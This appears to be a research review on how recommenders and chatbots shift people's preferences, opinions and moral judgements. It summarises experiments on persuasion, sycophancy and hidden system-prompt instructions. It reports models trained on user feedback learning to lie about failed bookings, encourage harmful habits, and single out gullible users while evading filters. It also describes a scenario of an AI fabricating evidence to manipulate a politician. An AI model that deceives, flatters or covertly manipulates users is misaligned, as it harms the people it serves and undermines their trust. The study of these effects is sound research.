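A designer may not know how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender predicted how long people would keep watching in that session and picked the video with the highest prediction. The length of a session also depends on what the system recommends next. When the company retrains the predictor on sessions that the latest version produced, the predictions come to reflect that version's later choices, and the next version improves on those choices. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a form of reinforcement learning. If the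 predictions are accurate enough, a system that seems short-sighted ends up with the same policy as one that planned for the whole session from the start.

The effect may be weaker in practice because predictions are often poor, audiences change, and companies filter the recommendations before anyone sees them. Still, a company trying to build a short-sighted system could train a far-sighted one without noticing.

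### What counts as doing nothing

These definitions all rely on the inaction policy, but it is often unclear what inaction would be. Even in the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice is somewhat arbitrary. They treated showing honest news as inaction because they expected a site that ranks posts by upvotes, such as Reddit, to do so by default. If clickbait were the default, showing people honest news would count as influencing them. Inaction is even harder to define for a chatbot, because it could mean refusing to answer, giving the blandest possible answer or not existing.

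The objection grows stronger as AI spreads. If AI systems choose a woman's news and music and help her with her work, switching off one assistant leaves her with all the others. Earlier AI systems would have partly shaped her "natural" development. Kanwal and Tran, who discuss the DR-MDP model, treat influence on preferences as unavoidable and do not look for a neutral system.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the inaction policy remains useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful where they can't define one. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help determine whether a given system has influenced a given person. We can often avoid the problem by comparing two designs that a company could release, such as a feed that trains on clicks and one that trains on what users say a month later. This comparison works even in a world full of AI. It can show whether the designer's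 choice affects what users want, which is what the four-step argument depends on, though it can't show that either feed leaves people as they would have been without it.

### Recommenders and chatbots with simulated users

Researchers first tested these ideas on simulated people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences shift in response to what they see. Some of the recommenders paid a penalty for causing such shifts. The researchers then scored the recommendations by several sets of preferences, with these results in one of their comparisons:

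| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at its current users' satisfaction would choose the recommender with no penalty, even though that recommender is worth about zero by the users' original preferences. The experiment measures preferences directly, which few others do, but only because the researchers wrote the rules by which the users change. It shows that training can find and exploit such rules if they exist. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also cites 2023 work by Kasirzadeh and Evans as showing such incentives in recommender systems. When Carroll and colleagues wrote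 in 2024, it was still an open question whether the recommenders that companies run discover harmful long-term strategies.

Williams and colleagues carried out a similar test with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users, played by language models, who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each round, they made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, and then repeated the process with the new version. They used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

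- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful impulses such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
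- In political conversations, the model learned to agree with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of most of them. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed similar problems.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users tend to reward harmful encouragement. They described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in this group while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could still identify these users when the descriptions no longer called them gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them from other users. Paid raters are harder to target this way because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

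Such targeting makes problems hard for a designer to notice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored much like the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In this experiment, having a clear intention and acting on it was therefore not enough to control the models' behaviour, though better tests and filters might help.

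The results are better evidence that models exploit preferences than that they change them. In the therapy and political settings, the users already wanted agreement, and the model learned to supply it. The advice setting comes closest to changing someone, because the users began undecided. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so training rewarded the model for persuading them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also let the model plan over as many as ten steps, where theory suggests that influence should earn more reward, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two steps.

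The experiments used simulated users, partly because it might be unethical to give real people such a chatbot. A separate 2024 study by Wen and colleagues used human judges and found that training on human feedback could lead language models to mislead the judges into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. This is evidence that the problem isn't limited to simulated people, but the study concerned beliefs rather than preferences.

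### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update brought the same kind of feedback into the training of a product with about 500 million weekly users. The update included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes to how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

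Training can start to favour flattery without anyone wanting it to. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and clicks for 20%, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, the flattering one scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

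As in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the usual tests gave little warning. The results of OpenAI's behavioural tests generally looked good, and the company did not require a test for sycophancy before release. Afterwards, it committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when trial users liked the new model.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause was an early assessment. The company did not report results from training the model without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. But the episode is good evidence that an objective can produce behaviour its designer has explicitly discouraged. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, traced the problem to intended qualities, such as being supportive, which "can have unintended side effects."

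The company also wrote, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation treats flattery like clickbait, which people like at first and resent later. If that is right, training on longer-term feedback should help. But if flattery gives people a lasting taste for more of it, longer-term feedback could reward it even more strongly, as in Bob's case.

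The experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to both possibilities. The warm versions lost much of their lead in how engaging people found them, but they still left people more interested in AI companionship. A company that trained its assistant on people's enjoyment might therefore make it less warm, while one that trained on people's intention to return might make it warmer.

The April update provides little evidence about whether models change users' preferences. Users had the new version for only a few days, and a thumbs-up can't show whether the model led someone to like a reply or she would have liked it anyway.

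### What X's feed changed

An experiment on the social network X followed real users for longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia, 4,965 people took part.

Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active on the site, and their political opinions moved to the right. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The feed had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

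Greater activity shows only that the feed held people's attention. Their view of the investigations is an attitude to one subject. The change in priorities comes closest to a change of preference because it concerns how people rank issues, but it could come from new beliefs, such as the belief that crime is rising. Party loyalty did not change, which suggests that seven weeks of the feed did not affect people's more settled commitments.

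Switching the algorithm off did not have the reverse effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them, so their chronological feeds also contained those activists' posts. People choose which accounts to follow, so continuing to follow one is some evidence of a lasting preference for its posts. The evidence is weak because people may not bother to unfollow accounts.

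This asymmetry illustrates the problem of using inaction as a baseline. Once the algorithm has helped someone choose whom to follow, even a chronological feed, the obvious version of "doing nothing", is partly the algorithm's work. Earlier experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched users to a chronological feed and found little effect on their politics. Nature Asia notes that those studies could not establish whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the experiments began.

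Gauthier and colleagues assigned people to different feeds but didn't vary what the feeds were trained for, so we can't determine from their results why the algorithm moved people to the right. Training for engagement might have favoured conservative posts because they kept people on the site in 2023, or someone at X might have wanted that result. Even if engagement training was the cause, the change in opinion could be a side effect that didn't increase engagement. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to feeds trained for different purposes and measure their preferences some months later.

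## How far AI changes opinions when instructed to

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said "violated xAI's internal policies and core values." According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its usual review and that the company had reversed it. SpaceDaily reports that xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and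 have a team monitor the chatbot around the clock.

xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. In July, it removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, commented in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who can edit a prompt can therefore change what a chatbot tells the public within hours, though the result may not be what they wanted. By xAI's account, the person who edited the prompt in May wasn't even acting for the company.

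The incident doesn't show that Grok changed anyone's mind. Users would have had to see the answers and find them convincing, and many probably found them absurd. To test whether such instructions change opinions, researchers write the instructions themselves, randomly assign people to differently instructed chatbots, and ask for their opinions afterwards. If the groups end up with different opinions, the instructions caused the difference. Most of these experiments measure attitudes or factual beliefs, which are only indirect evidence about preferences.

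### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. They instructed the models to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

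The researchers then measured how much various changes to the model or its instructions added to this effect.

| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (companies' finished models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
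| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The persuasion reward model in the table resembles the ones developers use in RLHF, but it scores replies by how much they are likely to change someone's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need one of the largest models.

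Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product, also made a large difference when companies did it themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be about the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, in which case the increase was a side effect of pursuing some other aim.

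Models that made more factual claims persuaded people more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and instructing models to use facts was more persuasive than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. But the claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds, because telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

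Personalisation had only a small effect in Hackenburg's experiments, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. However, Hackenburg's models were given at most a participant's initial opinion, her reasons for it and nine facts such as her age and party. An assistant that had talked to her every day for a year would have much more information about her, and she might trust it.

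### Voters in three countries

Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked over 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, 2025). According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was instructed to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to each participant's political preferences.

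A chatbot promoting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one promoting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they planned to vote.

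Rand suggested in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans' opinions shifted less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. The largest shift fits this explanation. Scientific American reports that it occurred among 500 people who talked to chatbots about a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. If Rand is right, chatbots will most influence people's opinions on questions they have barely thought about, which might include many of the questions they bring to an assistant.

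About a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Nature Asia cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear whether the same would happen in a real campaign.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled humans could match chatbots in such conversations. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Each participant exchanged typed messages with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they discussed a British policy for about 14 minutes.

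| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had picked the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place. They then included more facts in their messages, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

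The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. As in the 2025 experiments, the information didn't have to be true to persuade people, and participants were largely unable to tell when it wasn't.

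The influence is hard to classify as rational persuasion or manipulation because the chatbot gives people reasons, but few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. An operator meets Klenk's definition of a manipulator if they tell a chatbot to produce as many claims as possible because that wins arguments, without caring whether the claims are true.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more on average than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. A donation is better evidence of a preference than a stated attitude. But £1 is a small sum, and when the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months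 later, they could no longer detect either effect.

The effects on attitudes also faded. The researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

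People may also resist a chatbot less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The participants in Hackenburg's 2026 experiments didn't know whom they were talking to, so the results may understate how much a chatbot influences people who know it is one.

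### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be accurate

An operator might also want people to believe something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Fact-checking showed that 91% of the theories in the first three experiments were false.

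| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the same model moved people about equally far towards or away from a conspiracy theory, depending on one instruction. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of cases. Participants also rated the chatbot promoting the theory as more informative than the one debunking it. As with flattery, a company could not detect the harm from such ratings.

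In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds but left debunking almost as effective as before. One reason is that in 15% of the promoting conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. But even when GPT-4o argued for the theory as instructed, it was only 64% as effective as without the accuracy instruction.

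The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A chatbot can mention every suspicious circumstance and leave out the innocent explanations, and Costello and colleagues note that fact-checkers can't flag a claim that is accurate on its own. An instruction to be accurate therefore limits operators, but a determined operator could still mislead people with true statements.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other three. It complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. The operator's instruction had the opposite of its intended effect, probably because of how OpenAI had trained the model. A designer can therefore keep some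 influence over users' opinions even when someone else writes the instructions.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The debunking chatbots reduced the share of people who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, they changed private beliefs a great deal but raised this share by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations when they share something that may be false. If so, false beliefs that a chatbot creates may spread less readily between people than its corrections do.

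The false beliefs were also easy to undo. After the experiment, a second chatbot corrected the first one's claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But an operator who set out to mislead people outside a laboratory would not arrange for a correction.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation about a subject the researchers had chosen. Someone who uses an assistant to plan meals and fix spreadsheets may go for months without mentioning politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore tested how much an operator's hidden instruction could change users' political views in conditions closer to ordinary use.

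They built their own assistant, with web search, voice conversations and the other features of a commercial product. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026 the researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the system prompt now contained a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.
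- Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The secret instruction told the assistant to wait for a conversation about a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then slip in a sentence or two arguing for basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation and could not mention basic income if no natural opening arose. The researchers chose the topic to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it relates to many everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies might also have an interest in promoting it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

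After eight weeks, the researchers measured opinions with three questions, each on a five-point scale. They report the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
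| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true effect in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the hidden arguments starts just below zero, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate. The researchers call the result statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which checks only whether opinions moved in the direction the assistant argued. The *p*-value was 0.025, meaning that if the hidden arguments had no effect, chance would produce a shift at least this large in that direction in about one in forty studies. A two-sided test, which checks for shifts in either direction, would give about 0.05, the usual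 threshold for significance. It is therefore uncertain whether the hidden arguments had any effect, but they clearly had far less than the open conversation.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

After five weeks, only a third of the group with the secret instruction had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then gave every user a daily economics story and suggestions for conversations about money, which raised the figure to 60%. Overall, the assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

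Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instruction increased the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those additional people, their opinions shifted by 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the gap, and the arguments must also have been about five times less effective on the people who received them.

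The hidden arguments were shorter than the open ones. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a conversation with hidden arguments, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Repeating the hidden arguments didn't seem to make them more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to make such arguments. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

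Timing may explain some of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but measured the effect of the hidden arguments days or weeks after many people had seen them. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to argue in the last 24 hours, the shift was 0.10 instead of 0.034, although those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. If it faded as the effects did in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, where about 40% remained after a month, the effect of one open conversation would have fallen to about 0.14, still about four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments.

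A side experiment on the same platform suggests that secrecy did not cause the arguments' weak effect. In July, before the main study, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction for conversations about social media, either to argue that it is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They also paid users to discuss the subject. Users with the one-sided assistant became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments on basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine.

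The two experiments differed in whether people raised the topic, but also in that the social media instruction told the assistant to make a full case rather than a passing remark. In both, the assistant hid its purpose, and it influenced people much more when the researchers had arranged for them to talk about the topic.

### What the field experiment can and can't rule out

Some features of the study probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in real life. The researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which gave the assistant more chances to bring up basic income. They also expect opinions on more divisive issues to be harder to change. But payment could also have made persuasion harder, if people held some conversations only to reach ten and didn't read the replies closely. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might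 see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

A company could go further than these researchers, who only changed the system prompt. It could train a system specifically for persuasion, which made systems more persuasive in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments. It could also slant its assistant's answers on many subjects at once, or choose which sources the assistant relied on. The study tested a single policy, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a general slant over several years.

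More forceful persuasion might put users off, however. Even with the restrained instruction, people rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they didn't use it less during the study. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages from real users. A reward model that predicts which replies people like scored these replies lower than the ones with hidden arguments. If real users also like the openly persuasive replies less, training on their ratings would tend to remove the political messages that a company had told its assistant to deliver. The company could avoid this by giving the ratings less weight, but it might then lose customers.

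The experiment also shows that opposite instructions don't always have equally large effects. The instructions for and against basic income differed only in which side they told the assistant to take, and the researchers had tuned them so that the assistant would raise the topic about equally often. But people whose assistant favoured basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose assistant opposed it. The hidden arguments also moved opponents of basic income more than supporters, by 0.057 standard deviations against 0.022. The open conversation moved supporters more, so the difference wasn't because supporters were harder to persuade. A company may therefore find it easier to shift opinions in one direction than the other, because of tendencies in the model that the company didn't choose.

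### Persuasive power and the opportunity to persuade

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Those experiments measure how far a conversation moves someone, but influence on the public also depends on how often such conversations occur. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that few people may choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite supporting data from Anthropic. In one week of September 2026, just before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics or social issues.

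Simon likewise says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter would cost a campaign between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

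A company that already runs a popular assistant doesn't have to pay to reach its users, so a small effect on each of them could add up. Suppose it has 100 million adult users and a hidden instruction moves support for some policy by 1 percentage point, as in the field experiment. A million people would then change sides. Open conversations moved support by 21 points, so the company would need nearly 5 million people to have one to get the same result. The hidden method might be easier, since the company could apply it to everyone by editing a single prompt.

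But the estimate of 1 point is very imprecise. By the study's confidence interval, the result could be anything from 1.6 million people moving away from the intended view to 3.7 million moving towards it. A shift of 3.7 million would decide many elections, and Velez and colleagues accept that even small effects could matter in a close one. The calculation also assumes that nobody discovers the instruction. An instruction that reaches 100 million people affects many conversations, and outsiders can look for it by asking the assistant the same questions every week. Grok's users noticed an instruction within hours, although it was much cruder.

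Rival companies might also argue for different sides and partly cancel out each other's influence, as Hayek said of advertisers, unless similar training methods gave their models similar views.

Opportunities to persuade may also become more common. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which a politician's AI tries to turn her against a trusted adviser. The AI criticises him directly, but she also reads a think-tank report it fabricated and constituent emails, some of them synthetic. When she asks for the case in his favour, it shows her only the weakest arguments. Because the AI controls much of what she reads, it doesn't have to wait for a natural opening. No experiment has tested influence on that scale, and the scenario depends on her having few sources that the AI can't affect.

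Feeds already have some of this advantage. X's algorithm, which shifted users' political priorities, could show them posts about crime or inflation before they mentioned either subject. An assistant that chose people's news every morning could do the same, and would also have the persuasive power that chatbots have shown in conversation. The daily economics story in the field experiment was a small step in this direction, and helped nearly double the number of people the hidden arguments reached.

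## How far AI changes moral judgements and values

A chatbot may persuade someone to support basic income without changing her values. Several research teams have tested whether using AI also changes people's moral judgements and values.

### Measuring values and moral leanings

A standard questionnaire for values is Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, describe in detail. It contains 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). There are three portraits for each of 19 values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites conflict, and sorts them into four groups:

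- openness to change, such as independence and excitement
- self-enhancement, such as achievement and power
- conservation, such as security and tradition
- self-transcendence, such as care for other people

Openness to change and self-enhancement make up the personal side of the circle, while conservation and self-transcendence make up the social side.

Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3. Researchers therefore subtract a person's average rating from each of her scores. This can mislead when only one value changes. Suppose a woman rates self-enhancement 4 and self-transcendence 5, and her average is 4.5, so her adjusted scores are −0.5 and +0.5. If she later raises self-enhancement to 5 and changes nothing else, her average rises to about 4.7 and both adjusted scores become +0.3. She seems to care less about others because her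 self-transcendence score fell from +0.5 to +0.3, although she gave those portraits the same ratings as before.

Researchers often study moral judgement with dilemmas, such as whether to injure one person to save several. Deontological judgements rest on moral rules, like one against harming people, while utilitarian judgements rest on how much well-being results. People may approve of the injury because they care about the outcome or because harming someone doesn't trouble them much. Process dissociation, a method Conway and Gawronski published in 2013, distinguishes these two reasons. It uses ten dilemmas in which harm brings the better outcome and ten in which harm brings too little benefit. In the second ten, harm is wrong by both deontological and utilitarian standards.

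Let *I* be the rate at which someone rejects harm when it brings the better outcome, and *C* the rate at which she rejects it when it brings too little benefit. Her outcome-based leaning, *U* = *C* − *I*, measures how much the outcome affects her answers. Her rule-based leaning, *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*), estimates how often she rejects harm when the outcome doesn't determine her answer.

| | Anna | Ben |
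| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects harm that brings too little benefit (*C*) | 90% | 50% |
| Rejects harm that brings the better outcome (*I*) | 40% | 40% |
| Outcome-based leaning (*U*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rule-based leaning (*D*) | 0.8 | 0.44 |

Two people can be equally likely to approve of harm that brings a benefit, even if one of them cares more than the other about both outcomes and rules. Caring about outcomes and caring about rules are therefore not opposites, and a chatbot could strengthen one without weakening the other.

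### Chatbots with moral instructions

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from outcomes. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the chatbots to discuss every dilemma with before judging it again. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone once more. The researchers scaled the scores so that 0 is the average over all three rounds.

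| Leaning | Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Lyu and colleagues found that each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and had no significant effect on the other. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) in rule-based leaning and 0.98 in outcome-based leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A difference of 0.90 means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 82% of the lower group, and at 0.53 the figure is about 70%.

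These effects are large, but participants had already discussed the dilemmas the researchers tested them on. Lyu and colleagues conclude from the persistence of the effects that people internalised the chatbot's principles. But the effects would also persist if participants merely remembered what they had decided about each dilemma, and two weeks may not be long enough to forget. Testing people on new dilemmas at the end would have helped distinguish these explanations.

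The second study by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether values changed, because it also measured views on subjects beyond the dilemmas. They assigned 274 Americans to the rules chatbot, the outcomes chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including freedom of abortion, compulsory vaccination, restrictions on guns and the death penalty. The chatbots had no instructions to argue about these policies.

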